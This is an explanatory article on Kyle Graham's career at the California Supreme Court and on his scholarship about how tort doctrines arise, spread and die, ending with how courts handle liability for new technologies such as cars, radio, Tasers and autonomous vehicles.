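# Kyle Graham: Former Santa Clara Law Professor and Historian of Tort Law

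## Who is Kyle Graham, and what has he done in the law?

Kyle Graham is an American lawyer and a historian of tort law, the law under which injured people can sue whoever caused their injuries. In January 2023 he became chief supervising attorney of the California Supreme Court, the top post on its legal staff. Before that he was a professor at Santa Clara University School of Law. As a scholar, he is known for his articles on how the rules of tort law appear, spread from state to state and disappear, and for a 2012 article on how tort law has absorbed new technologies. The title of the 2012 article mentions autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves for all or part of a trip.

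### Career

The California Supreme Court announced Graham's appointment as chief supervising attorney on 27 January 2023. SCAN's *New CSC Chief Supervising Atty* (2023), a post on a blog for appellate lawyers in Southern California, reproduces the career history from the announcement. Graham took his law degree at Yale in 2001. He then clerked for William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, and worked as a staff attorney to Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court, an associate at the large law firm Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher, a deputy district attorney in Mono County, and a professor at Santa Clara. He returned to the Supreme Court in 2017 as assistant chief supervising attorney.

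The history has no dates between 2001 and 2017, but other sources give some. Graham's entry in the State Bar of California's public register of lawyers, *Kyle Fletcher Graham # 218560*, shows that he was admitted to practice on 19 December 2001. In *Portraits of Jake* (2023), a set of tributes in the California Supreme Court Historical Society's magazine, the CSCHS Review, Graham wrote that he first joined the court in 2004 as an "annual attorney", expecting a short stay. This was presumably the job with Moreno, though Graham did not name his justice. If so, a single clerkship would not normally fill the two or three years between law school and that job, and the official list may not be strictly chronological.

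Graham was a deputy district attorney, or prosecutor, in Mono County, a thinly populated part of the eastern Sierra Nevada. He later wrote about prosecutors as a scholar. His article *Overcharging*, published in the Ohio State Journal of Criminal Law in 2014, addressed the complaint that prosecutors file more charges, or heavier ones, than a case warrants. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia had recently called the practice a predictable, if regrettable, part of plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence.

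In the same article, Graham gave his rank at Santa Clara as assistant professor, a more junior title than the "professor" used in the court's announcement. He was already on the faculty in March 2013, when the American Judges Association circulated the article's abstract in *Is Justice Scalia Right?* (2013).

Graham credited his return to the court largely to Jake Dear, whom he later succeeded. Dear spent about 40 years at the court and held the top staff post from 2007. That year, Dear and Edward Jessen published an article on how often courts elsewhere follow the decisions of each state's high court, a question close to Graham's work on how tort rules spread. When Dear died in June 2026, former Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye quoted Graham and other colleagues of Dear's in *In memoriam* (2026). Neither that piece nor the State Bar's register, which lists Graham as an active lawyer at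 the court's San Francisco address, gives his title.

### What a chief supervising attorney does

Each of the California Supreme Court's seven justices has five staff attorneys, according to the court's handbook, *The Supreme Court of California* (2019), though some justices fill a few of those positions with one-year law clerks. Three central staffs handle criminal, civil and death-penalty matters for the whole court. As of 2013, they employed another 45 attorneys and three directors. That makes more than 80 lawyers, not counting the Chief Justice's extra attorneys for administrative work.

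The chief supervising attorney oversees this staff and also heads the Chief Justice's chambers, so the job mixes management with casework. In the CSCHS Review tributes, Cantil-Sakauye recalled meeting Dear to discuss legal issues, internal procedures and personnel. Her predecessor, Ronald George, remembered a case in which Dear found legislative history and decisions from the 1860s and 1880s that experienced counsel on both sides had missed. The court then asked the parties for further briefs.

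*Opening in Chief's Chambers!* (SCAN, 2025) reprints a recruitment notice describing the daily work of attorneys in the Chief Justice's chambers. They help the Chief Justice draft memoranda and opinions, criticize drafts from the other justices' chambers, and recommend how the court should resolve the legal issues in a case. Staff attorneys therefore write parts of what the court publishes, which raises the question of whether its tort opinions since 2017 show what Graham thinks.

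The court receives more than 10,000 petitions and other filings each year. A central staff attorney typically writes a memorandum on each petition for review, recommending whether to hear the case. The justices then vote at a weekly conference that no staff member attends, and it takes four votes to accept a case. They grant 5% or fewer of the petitions for review.

The Chief Justice then assigns each accepted case to a justice who voted to hear it. That justice circulates a "calendar memorandum" proposing an outcome, and the other six reply in writing that they agree, disagree or want changes. After oral argument, the justices meet in private again and take a tentative vote. A justice in the majority writes the opinion, the others may ask for changes or write their own, and the court files its decision within 90 days of argument.

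A staff attorney's sentence therefore survives only if a justice adopts it and at least three more agree to it. The attorney is also working toward a position that someone else has chosen. For example, Graham recalls that during his first stint at the court, Dear, another staff lawyer, told him that a memorandum Graham had helped his justice prepare had scored some "debating points" against the outcome Dear preferred.

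Graham may well still affect how a tort case comes out, since he has studied the history of tort doctrine for years and now advises the Chief Justice. But the drafts and memoranda are internal, and a reader of the finished opinion cannot tell his contribution from anyone else's, so readers have to look for his views on tort law in the work he signed.

### The tort law behind his work

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Civil wrongs differ from crimes, for which a prosecutor brings the case and the defendant may go to prison. The same act can be both a tort and a crime, so a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist may face a criminal charge from the county and a tort suit from the cyclist.

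Most American tort law is common law, which judges make by deciding cases. A doctrine is a legal rule, or set of rules, that courts apply across many cases. When the California Supreme Court adopts a tort doctrine, every lower court in California has to follow it, but courts in Ohio may adopt or reject it. In either state, the legislature can override the courts by statute. Tort law therefore differs from state to state, and lawyers who want a new rule have to win it in one state after another. Graham and other scholars use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a rule from one state's courts to another's.

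The doctrines most important to his work are easiest to see in an ordinary accident. Suppose a man buys a stepladder at a hardware store and lends it to his neighbor. She climbs it to clear a gutter, a rung gives way, and she breaks her wrist. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $20,000. An engineer later finds that a rivet under the rung had a hidden crack when the ladder left the factory.

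She might sue the manufacturer for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to prove that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her fall, and that she suffered harm. The breach is hard to prove because a cracked rivet does not by itself show that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer may have tested its rivets as thoroughly as any sensible company would and still missed this one. If the jury believes that, she loses and bears the $20,000 herself. The evidence about testing is also in the manufacturer's files, which makes her case harder to prove. If such accidents rarely happen without carelessness, a judge can let the jury infer it from the accident itself, but the manufacturer can still respond with evidence that it took care.

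Strict products liability removes that defense by making a seller liable for harm from a defective product without proof that the seller was careless. The neighbor has to show that the ladder was defective when it left the manufacturer, that she was using it in a way the manufacturer could foresee, and that the defect caused her injury. The cracked rivet proves the first point, and the manufacturer owes her the $20,000 however good its testing was. In many states she could also sue the hardware store, even though it only sold the ladder in its packaging.

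The liability still has limits. If the ladder had been sound and she had lost her balance, she would have no claim. If the rivet had failed but she had also ignored a printed warning about where to stand, a California jury could assign her a quarter of the fault, and she would collect $15,000.

For much of the nineteenth century, the neighbor would probably have lost before a court considered the rivets, because of a rule called privity. It required an injured person to have a direct contract with the seller in order to sue. The neighbor had no contract with anyone, and even the man who bought the ladder had one only with the store. The classic authority is an English case of 1842, *Winterbottom v. Wright*, in which a mail-coach driver sued the contractor who had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair. The driver lost because the contractor had not made the promise to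 him.

American courts made exceptions, at first for things like mislabeled poison, and in 1916 New York's highest court went much further in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* Donald MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer, and it collapsed when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the defect by a reasonable inspection. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use its product, if careless construction would make the product dangerous. MacPherson could therefore win without a contract with Buick, though he still had to prove negligence.

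The California Supreme Court, where Graham later worked, took the next step. In 1944 it heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in it. The majority upheld her award by inferring negligence from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the pretense of looking for carelessness. He argued that a manufacturer can guard against defects in a way that a customer cannot, and that it can insure against the cost of injuries and spread that cost across everyone who buys the product.

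Traynor got his majority in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. William Greenman was using a combination power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His wife had bought him the tool for Christmas, so he had no contract of his own to rely on. The court held the manufacturer strictly liable in tort, and most other states adopted some version of the rule.

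The cracked rivet is a manufacturing defect because that one ladder came out worse than its blueprint. The case is harder if every ladder of that model has rungs that are too thin, because then the blueprint itself is in question. Since 1978 California has offered two ways to prove a design defect. The injured person can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or she can show that the design caused her injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Weighing benefits against risks is close to asking whether the designers took reasonable care, so strict liability and negligence can differ little in design cases.

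## How does Graham explain why tort rules arise, spread and die?

Graham's articles on doctrinal change are mostly about what happened around judicial opinions, whereas law students usually learn the path from *Winterbottom* to *Greenman* through the opinions themselves, with each judge understanding a little more than the last. He wrote first about how tort rules end, and later about where one famous rule came from and how new rules spread between states.

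### How a tort dies

A tort dies when a court or legislature abolishes it, or when people stop suing over it. Other scholars had already written about the deaths of particular torts. In *Why Torts Die*, Graham (2008) looked for a general explanation, as epidemiologists do for fatal diseases and conservation biologists do for extinctions.

Graham settled on six factors that affect whether a tort is abolished. Atmosphere is the culture surrounding the tort. Arguments are the case against it, and audiences are the people who hear that case and can act on it, chiefly judges and legislators. Agents push for abolition or resist it. Alternatives are other ways of dealing with the same wrong. Attributes are features of the tort itself that make it easier or harder to abolish.

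The old torts about love and marriage are a good test of the six. In the early twentieth century, most states let a husband sue his wife's lover for "criminal conversation", a civil claim for adultery. A spouse could sue an outsider for estranging the couple, which was called alienation of affections. A woman could sue a man who broke a promise to marry her, and a father could sue the man who seduced his daughter. In 1935 Indiana's legislature abolished most of these claims, and several other states followed within a few years.

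By then attitudes had turned against treating a wife's affection as her husband's property. But critics mainly argued that the suits enabled blackmail. A plaintiff could threaten to file a suit, true or false, and a rich man would pay to keep it out of the newspapers. A legislator could accept that argument and still hold very traditional views of marriage. Legislators were also a better audience than judges, because they could abolish several torts in one statute without waiting for a case.

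The agent in Indiana was Roberta West Nicholson, the only woman in the legislature, and her sponsorship of the bill made it harder to defend the suits as protection for women. Betrayed spouses also had alternatives, because they could still seek a divorce and perhaps alimony. Two attributes of the torts supported the blackmail argument. Awards were unpredictable because lost affection has no measurable dollar value, and a complaint could ruin a reputation the day the plaintiff filed it.

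Graham thinks changing times alone rarely explain a tort's death. In his view, they end a tort only if they produce arguments that suit the people with the power to end it, and only if the tort's attributes and the available alternatives support those arguments. Otherwise the tort may adapt and survive.

North Carolina fits this well. Attitudes to marriage changed there too, but the state kept both alienation of affections and criminal conversation. The people who accepted the critics' arguments lacked the power to act on them. The state's intermediate appeals court tried to abolish both claims in 1984, but the state supreme court threw out that decision the next year. In 2009 the legislature narrowed the claims without ending them.

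Graham lists six factors but doesn't weight them, so someone who already knows that a tort is dead can nearly always find an argument, an agent and an alternative to explain its death. He complained that earlier studies of single torts had little predictive use, but he built his own model by surveying torts that were dead or dying. A harder test would be to rate some healthy torts on the six factors and see whether the ratings predict which ones decline. Still, the framework is useful as a list of possible causes to check, and it explains the difference between Indiana and North Carolina better than a general change in attitudes does.

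### Where strict products liability came from

Graham also distrusted single-cause explanations of how a rule arises. In *Strict Products Liability at 50*, Graham (2014) told the history of strict products liability four times, first as scholars generally tell it and then in versions he labeled populist, functionalist and contingent. Robert Pushaw (2025), in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, gives much of the detail while arguing against Graham.

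Graham called George Priest's work the leading example of the standard kind of history. Priest, a Yale law professor, argued in 1985 that ideas drove the change. He said that from about 1930 law professors developed a theory called enterprise liability, which held that businesses should pay for the injuries their products cause. Its supporters gave much the same reasons as Justice Traynor did in Gladys Escola's case, and stressed that having to pay for accidents gives a company a reason to prevent them.

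As Pushaw summarizes the argument, three professors mattered most. Fleming James wanted to shift losses from injured people, who were usually poor, to companies that could spread them. In 1956 he and Fowler Harper published a treatise full of cases that lawyers could cite for exceptions to the fault requirement. Friedrich Kessler attacked the standard-form contracts that consumers had to accept if they wanted the goods. William Prosser combined these ideas and was in a position to turn them into a rule.

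Prosser was the chief drafter of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the institute's summaries, though they are not required to. In 1964 the institute approved Section 402A, a rule holding sellers strictly liable for physical harm from unreasonably dangerous defective products.

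Prosser cited forty cases to show that the law was already moving toward strict products liability. Priest checked them two decades later and found that only three clearly supported it and another five possibly did. In the other thirty-two, courts had merely relaxed the privity rule and let the plaintiff recover for negligence or breach of an implied warranty, a promise about the goods that the law treats as part of a sale. Fourteen states nevertheless adopted Section 402A within three years, and 41 within ten.

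Priest's count supports his view that the professors were ahead of the courts. But in thirty-two of the cases he counted, courts were already helping injured consumers by other means, so Graham's three alternatives remain possible.

His populist version starts with plaintiffs and their lawyers. After the Second World War, consumers knew more about their rights, and a growing number of personal-injury lawyers were ready to represent them. Graham built on a 1994 article by Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey, who stressed the role of a national association of trial lawyers that began in 1946. The association added products-liability lawyers in 1950. In the 1960s it set up an exchange where members shared recent cases, strategies and the names of expert witnesses, so a lawyer with a first product case could draw on what others had learned. According to Pushaw, Graham also pointed out that product cases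 paid much better than other injury work and that lawyers could think of them as a noble cause.

The functionalist version concerns the huge number of cases, from the 1940s to the 1960s, in which bottles exploded, shattered or chipped. The most famous involved Gladys Escola's exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Under negligence law, a case like hers could become an investigation of a bottling plant. *Exploding Bottles*, a guide by a lawyer at the Cleveland firm of Spangenberg, Hasenflue and Shibley, takes the reader through a plant, starting with the dirty empties returned in cases and whatever children had put inside them. It prepares the reader for the bottler's evidence about tests and inspections, including the possible defense that the production process was itself an adequate inspection.

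All this effort went into proving carelessness, which courts were often willing to infer from the accident anyway. Strict liability would have led to much the same result in many of these cases with far less work. Graham argued that the bottles gave judges an unusually clear practical reason to prefer strict liability to negligence, and that judges could then extend the same reasoning to other products.

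In the contingent version, strict products liability might have rested on warranty, which belongs to contract law, instead of tort. In 1960, three years before *Greenman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court had used warranty to reach a similar result. Claus Henningsen had bought a car, and his wife Helen was driving it when it swerved into a wall. As Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains, the court held that a carmaker's implied warranty covered some people besides the buyer. Helen Henningsen could therefore rely on a form of strict liability without a contract of her own. The drawback of warranties is that sellers can disclaim them, although the court refused to enforce the disclaimer in this case.

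Most states chose tort, but Graham counted five that instead expanded warranty law to do a similar job. In Massachusetts, for example, an injured person can sue a manufacturer for breach of warranty even if she bought nothing from it. Graham thought the other states chose tort because of the order of events. Warranty still gave consumers little protection in the 1950s and early 1960s, so tort looked like the better route. By the time states loosened their warranty rules in the early 1970s, Section 402A was dominant. If they had loosened them ten years earlier, injured people like the neighbor who fell from the stepladder might now sue in contract.

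Graham concluded that scholars overlook such histories because of recurring habits and biases in how they describe the development of tort doctrine. Later work on privity gives him some support. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, argues that nineteenth-century American courts routinely ignored or rejected the privity defense, and that manufacturers were generally liable for negligence. If she is right, the familiar story that privity protected manufacturers is wrong, and the neighbor might have had a decent claim long before *MacPherson*. The reform of the 1960s would still have removed the need to prove carelessness, but the law it changed would have been much less hostile to consumers.

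### Does the timing favor the professors?

Pushaw groups Graham with Gary Schwartz and David Owen, two torts scholars who also traced strict products liability to broad political and social change. These critics pointed to the New Deal, postwar suspicion of big business, the safety laws Congress passed in the 1950s and the liberalism of the 1960s.

Pushaw's main reply is to ask why, if sympathy for consumers had been building since the 1930s, courts did not adopt strict liability in 1938 or 1952. They adopted it rapidly from the mid-1960s, soon after the professors had come to agree on it, so he considers that agreement the most likely trigger. He rejects the idea that the slow trends reached a tipping point, because the same trends did not transform other areas of law and because voters elected Richard Nixon in 1968 and 1972, while strict liability was still spreading.

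This is a good argument against a history of slow trends alone. It is weaker against Graham, partly because the professors' ideas had also built up slowly. Traynor set out the main reasons for strict liability in 1944, and James had been writing about the distribution of losses since the 1930s. Pushaw answers that the professors reached a consensus only in the late 1950s, but that is a tipping point too. He could fairly respond that the professors agreed on this particular rule, while the public mood was general. But the bottle cases also supported this particular rule, and they were accumulating in the same years.

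Pushaw describes the bottle and warranty arguments in a footnote but never applies his argument about timing to them. He discusses the lawyers at more length and concludes that their role complements Priest's account, since they took their arguments from James and other scholars. He may well be right about where the arguments came from. But a professor's article cannot change the law until an injured person with a lawyer puts the argument to a court, and Graham's populist history is about that step.

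Pushaw asks why liberal judges in the 1960s did not also adopt other radical ideas, such as critical legal studies, a left-wing school of legal thought. This example does not work, because the movement took shape only in the late 1970s.

Priest's later work also makes the events of 1964 look less sudden. In 1989 he argued that the drafters of Section 402A were thinking mainly of manufacturing defects, like the ladder's cracked rivet. Of the 54 examples in their official comments, 51 involved such defects, and most people injured by them were already winning their cases. Pushaw agrees and accepts that, as of 1964, the critics were right to see strict liability as the last step in a gradual process.

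He thinks the real break came later, when courts extended strict liability to bad designs in the late 1960s and to inadequate warnings in the 1970s. But by then the trial lawyers' exchange was already operating. Pushaw adds that the modern class action of 1966 and a 1968 law on combining similar federal cases made product suits far more profitable. He offers this as support for Priest, but it is also a reason to take the lawyers' role seriously.

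Pushaw therefore makes a strong case that professors supplied the rule and its wording, but he does not show that their agreement was enough to make the courts adopt it.

More generally, a sudden change may not have a sudden cause. In *Diffusion of Legal Innovations*, Engel, Klement and Weinshall (2017) studied all 2,056 class actions filed in Israel from the procedure's introduction in 2006 to August 2012. Law firms hardly used the procedure for more than two years, and then filings grew roughly exponentially.

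The law had not changed again in between. Firms were more likely to bring their first class action when others were filing them, and when those others were winning. State supreme courts differ from law firms looking for fees, but if courts also watch one another, earlier adoptions could have prompted some of the later ones in the burst after 1964, whatever started the burst.

### How a rule crosses state lines

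Graham examined how new tort doctrines spread from court to court in "The Diffusion of Doctrinal Innovations in Tort Law", published in the Marquette Law Review in 2015. Political scientists had already studied the subject for decades, and their findings are relevant to the dispute over strict liability.

The starting point is *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations* (Canon and Baum, 1981), which followed 23 new tort doctrines through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. Researchers already knew a good deal about how statutes spread from one legislature to another. Canon and Baum wanted to know which state courts innovated most, what those courts had in common, and whether doctrines spread the way statutes do.

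They found that doctrines spread very differently, and they thought a major reason was that courts depend on litigants. A legislator who reads about a new rule in another state can introduce a bill at the next session, but a state supreme court has to wait until a suitable person gets hurt, sues, and appeals instead of settling. A court that would gladly adopt a rule may therefore adopt it late. This fits Graham's populist history well, since an association that helps lawyers find and argue product cases also gives courts more chances to change the law.

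A list of adoption dates is therefore also a poor guide to what judges thought. Suppose two state supreme courts both favor strict liability in 1964. If one gets a suitable case in 1965 and the other in 1972, the second will seem slower to accept the rule, even though the judges agreed all along.

Researchers have disagreed about whether states follow their neighbors in adopting tort doctrines. *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent among State Supreme Courts*, a study of how these courts cite one another, reports that Canon and Baum found little regional pattern in the order in which states adopted pro-plaintiff doctrines. But Lutz, in *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States*, studied eight tort doctrines and found clear regional leaders. Neighbors followed some of these states even though they were not early adopters nationally.

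Both findings could be right. If every region has a leader and some stragglers, then a state's region is a poor predictor of how early it will adopt a rule, even though neighboring states influence each other. Lutz also found that the regional leaders in legislation were mostly not the leaders in judge-made law, which fits Canon and Baum's view that the two processes differ.

Bird and Smythe's *Legal Precedents, Judicial Discretion, and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* is the study closest to the argument between Graham and Pushaw. They traced the spread of strict liability for manufacturing defects from state to state between 1962 and 1987, and tested which earlier decisions most influenced later ones. Courts seemed to look most to other states in the same federal circuit, the region covered by one federal appeals court. State supreme courts do not have to follow those federal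 courts on state tort law, so they were apparently influenced by the other states in their circuit as peers.

These network effects outweighed the economic and political variables in the study, so it is hard to explain why one state moved before another by its politics or economy. But a comparison between states cannot easily detect an influence that reached all of them at once, as a national change in mood or a national consensus among law professors would have.

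## What did Graham say about tort law and new technologies?

Judges who decide the first lawsuits over an invention have no doctrine made for it and little information about how it usually performs. In *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, Graham (2012) described five patterns that recur in the early years of such litigation. He first posted the article in February 2012, when no company yet sold a self-driving car.

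### A forecast and a history

The article appeared in a symposium issue of the Santa Clara Law Review (volume 52, number 4, 2012), which also included papers on what autonomous vehicles would mean for criminal law, privacy, insurance and the radio spectrum. In the paper closest to Graham's subject, *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) tried to predict who would pay when the vehicles crashed.

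Their argument starts from the fact that driver error causes most crashes. In a federal study of 5,471 crashes, driver factors were the primary cause of 5,096, and vehicle problems were the primary cause of 130. If the vehicle drives itself, there is usually no driver to blame, so the manufacturer will probably be liable for a larger share of the crashes that remain.

This could raise a manufacturer's costs even if crashes became much rarer. Suppose automation had prevented nine in ten of the driver-caused crashes in that study, leaving about 510. Total crashes would have fallen from 5,471 to about 885. But if manufacturers had to pay for the remaining driver-caused crashes as well as the 130 caused by vehicle failures, they would be liable for about 640 crashes instead of 130. Marchant and Lindor therefore worried that liability could deter companies from building vehicles that would make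 the roads safer overall.

They expected most lawsuits to be about design. Factories can copy software with few errors, so a single defective vehicle, like the stepladder with the cracked rivet, should be rare. Manufacturers could also warn about known failures fairly easily. An injured person would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

Marchant and Lindor looked at similar machines for hints about how juries would react to autonomous vehicles. They wrote that car owners had often won suits claiming that cruise control made their cars accelerate unexpectedly, although South Carolina's highest court had overturned the verdict against Ford in one of the cases they cited. They also described a 1949 decision about a collision caused by a plane on autopilot, in which the judge blamed the pilot for failing to keep a lookout. Marchant and Lindor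 thought this was a close analogy, but admitted that it was hard to predict whether courts would find any of these cases relevant.

Graham instead compared past inventions that had little in common except that they had all once been new, and looked for patterns in how courts and litigants had dealt with them. A carmaker can't use this method to work out what it will owe, but the method helps show how far to trust a forecast based on the most similar machine. Marchant and Lindor's main argument rests on who is controlling the vehicle, so it doesn't depend much on comparisons with similar machines. Their reading of the cruise-control and autopilot cases relies on such comparisons more and is therefore more open to doubt.

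### The first cases and the rules they leave behind

Graham's first point was that the earliest lawsuits about an invention may be quite unlike later ones, yet produce rules that last surprisingly long. He took his examples from automobiles, airplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. Cases from those fields illustrate his themes, whether or not he discussed them. One example is *Nason v. West*, decided in New York in 1900.

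The defendant's steam-powered carriage had frightened the plaintiffs' horse. The defendant had driven carefully, which ruled out ordinary negligence, so the plaintiffs had to show that the machine itself was wrongful. The court considered whether it was a nuisance, meaning an unlawful interference with other people's use of the street. It accepted that a machine might be a nuisance if it went "puffing and snorting through the streets, trailing clouds of steam and smoke". But the court found that this carriage was much like others that had proved practical on city streets. Horses might shy at it, but only because such carriages were still a novelty.

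So a careful motorist with an ordinary machine was not liable just because a horse bolted, but one who saw that a horse was terrified and kept coming could be. In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown*, an Indiana case of 1905, the plaintiff said that he was coming down the approach to a bridge over the Wabash River behind a gentle horse that had never met a car on the road. The approach was twenty feet wide, with a fence and a steep bank on each side for 230 feet, so he could not turn off. The company's car came toward him at twenty miles an hour, making a noise audible several hundred yards away. He and his companion signaled and shouted for it to stop until they could get clear.

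Legislatures wrote rules for this situation too. New York required a motorist to stop when the driver of a restive horse raised a hand, and the plaintiff in *Murphy v. Wait*, who was thrown from a wagon when the horse was frightened, relied partly on that law. A 1903 Kansas law required motorists to take every reasonable precaution against frightening horses, as the state's supreme court noted in *McDonald v. Yoder*. Huddy (1909) was already publishing a second edition of *The Law of Automobiles*, and remarked in its preface on how much attention legislatures were giving to the car.

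Within a generation, horses had mostly gone from the roads, and the typical car case involved a collision. But courts had already decided that cars were lawful vehicles and that drivers were liable only for carelessness. They had decided this partly in cases about startled animals, where a judge could reasonably expect the danger to fade as horses got used to engines. The danger of collisions did not fade, and American road crashes now kill about 40,000 people a year. Drivers are still generally liable only if they were negligent.

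The rule could have lasted on its merits, so this may not show that early cases have any special influence. Courts already applied negligence to carriages, and they might well have chosen it for cars even if the first plaintiff had been a pedestrian.

Aircraft are a better test because the early rule was unusual. In 1822 a New York court heard a case about a balloonist named Guille, who came down in another man's vegetable garden. He did about $15 of damage, and a crowd that rushed in to help or stare did much more. The court made him pay for all of it, $90. A century later, a model statute for the states made aircraft owners liable for injuries and damage on the ground even if no one had been careless, and the American Law Institute still endorsed strict liability for ground damage in 1977. But most people who die in plane crashes are on board, and passengers generally have to prove negligence.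 People on the ground did not choose to fly, which is a decent argument for treating them better, so even here the order of the cases may not fully explain the difference.

### Analogies that wear out

Courts often handle an invention by comparing it with something familiar. Graham thought these comparisons tended to rely on similarities of form and did not hold up over time. He also argued that analogies help determine which cases are brought. A lawyer in 1900 already knew about horses frightened by trains and steam engines, and could recognize the same claim when a car frightened a horse.

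Radio is a clear example. Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, had long distinguished written libel from spoken slander. Libel was usually easier to win because the plaintiff often did not have to prove a specific financial loss. A broadcast insult is spoken, but the speaker may be reading it from a page. In 1932 the Nebraska Supreme Court treated a political speech read over the air as libel and held that the station, like a newspaper, could be liable for what it published no matter how careful it had been.

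The comparison with newspapers made some sense for a speech that the station could have read in advance, but much less for a live remark. In 1939 Pennsylvania's highest court decided a case in which the singer Al Jolson, appearing on an NBC program, left his script to call a hotel "rotten". Nobody at NBC could have cut the remark before it aired, as an editor can cut a sentence before a newspaper goes to press. The court rejected the newspaper analogy and held that a broadcaster in NBC's position was not liable if it had taken reasonable care.

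The question of whether a script mattered lasted longer. New York's highest court held in 1947 that defamatory words were libel if the broadcaster read them from a script, but did not decide whether they were libel if he ad-libbed them. Listeners would have heard the same words either way, and the victim would have suffered the same damage. A rule based on the size of the audience would have made more sense, as one of the judges said at the time.

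This is easier to see afterwards, because a judge can see what a new machine looks like on the first day, while its usual effects may take years to learn. Courts also don't always choose the comparison that is closest in appearance. Lawyers in early car cases argued that the drivers of "devil wagons" should be liable without fault, as the keepers of vicious dogs were. The courts rejected that analogy, which was based on danger. They were probably right, since a driver steers a car but a keeper doesn't steer a dog, though the comparison fits a self-driving vehicle better.

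The same doubt applies to the autopilot case. The pilot in that 1949 case had the job of watching for other planes, but a passenger asleep in a fully autonomous car has no such job. Although a machine steers both the plane and the car while a person sits on board, that similarity may be of little help to a court deciding who should pay.

### Separating the risk from the benefit

In negligence cases and most design cases, a court has to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Graham argued that a new technology makes this hard because its unreasonable risks can be difficult to separate from the benefits people see in it.

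With an established product, a jury can often compare one model with another. If ten companies sell stepladders and nine use thicker rungs, the thin rung is probably a bad design. Juries had much less to compare with an early car. Its speed made it dangerous to the man on the Wabash bridge, but speed was also the reason to own one. The statutes about horses avoided this problem by regulating the driver instead of the car. They required drivers to stop when someone raised a hand, which was easy to do. Lawmakers could write that rule only because they had seen how the accidents happened.

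Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, shows how fully people can come to accept a risk of this kind. Cars cause deaths, injuries, pollution and urban sprawl, but their benefits are so large that hardly anyone proposes giving them up, and the debate is about reducing the harms. Common use also affects liability. Strict liability applies to an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which is one that carries a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. Driving a car is too common to qualify. Hubbard thought that courts might treat an experimental driverless vehicle as abnormally dangerous. If so, strict liability could later stop applying to the same vehicle because many people had bought it, even if it had become no safer.

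Graham wrote of the benefits an innovation is "perceived" to offer. The word matters for Tasers because their actual benefit depends on what officers would have done without them. A small chance that the shock will kill someone seems worth taking if the officer would otherwise have fired a gun, but not if the officer would otherwise have kept talking. A court reviewing the weapon's design would need to know how often each happens, and there may be no reliable figures in the first years after a product's launch.

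Marchant and Lindor foresaw a version of this problem for autonomous vehicles, and asked how much weight a jury would give to a vehicle's overall safety record. A vehicle might prevent many crashes that a human driver would have caused, but still hit someone a human driver would have avoided. That person can sue, but most of the people the vehicle saved will never know that it saved them.

### The trouble with being first

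The earliest users of a technology often take the largest risks, since its makers are still learning what can go wrong. But Graham suggested that early users may find it harder than later users to recognize that they have a claim and to win it.

To recognize a claim, a person needs some idea of how the product should behave. When a familiar car swerves by itself, the owner suspects a fault. The owner of a very early car might have blamed the road or his own inexperience, and few other owners could have told him otherwise.

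If he did sue, a jury could decide that anyone who bought such a machine had accepted the danger. Marchant and Lindor listed this defense, called assumption of risk, as a possible protection for makers of autonomous vehicles. Many early car owners also faced the privity rule, because they had bought from a dealer. Donald MacPherson overcame that obstacle in 1916, but his case involved a broken wooden wheel, a defect that a carriage maker of the previous century would have understood. A buyer who complained about something that cars had introduced would have had a harder time proving what the manufacturer should have done.

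The problem is worst when nobody knew about the danger. According to *Who Knew?*, an article about how courts treat undiscovered hazards, all but a handful of states reject a failure-to-warn claim unless the manufacturer knew, or could have known, of the hazard when it made the product. In one case the article discusses, a man named Rosa died after police used a Taser on him. His family argued that the manufacturer should have warned of acidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. A federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that the risk could not have been known when the company made the weapon.

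Rosa was not an early adopter in the ordinary sense, since the police had chosen the Taser. Samuel Powers, an Arizona sheriff's deputy, was closer to one. He fractured a vertebra in 2002 when he took a Taser shock during training. He sued over the lack of a warning and lost, and in 2007 an appeals court refused to judge the manufacturer by what people had learned since. Under this rule, the first injuries help make a risk known, and people hurt by products made afterwards can sue over it, but the first victims get nothing.

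One defense of the rule is that no company can warn of dangers it could not have discovered. But Justice Traynor's argument about spreading the cost of injuries applies to unknown dangers as well as known ones.

### Why the lawsuits come late

Graham's last theme was that people injured by an innovation may bring very few claims for a significant period after it appears, because they and their lawyers do not know whether they have a case or what it would be worth.

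The usual way of paying for injury suits in the United States makes this worse. The lawyer typically takes about a third of any award, pays the expenses in the meantime, and gets nothing if the client loses. In a routine car case with a $90,000 injury and a 60% chance of winning, the lawyer's expected fee is $18,000, which may well justify $5,000 of expenses. If the same injury involves a new product, the chance of winning might be 20% and the case might need $25,000 of expert testimony. The expected fee drops to $6,000, so a sensible lawyer turns the client away even if the claim is good.

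The lawyer's refusal also prolongs the uncertainty, because without a lawsuit there is no decision to guide the next lawyer. It can take an unusually large injury, or a lawyer willing to lose money, to produce the first ruling. After that, claims may come quickly, as they eventually did with the Israeli class actions that Engel and colleagues studied.

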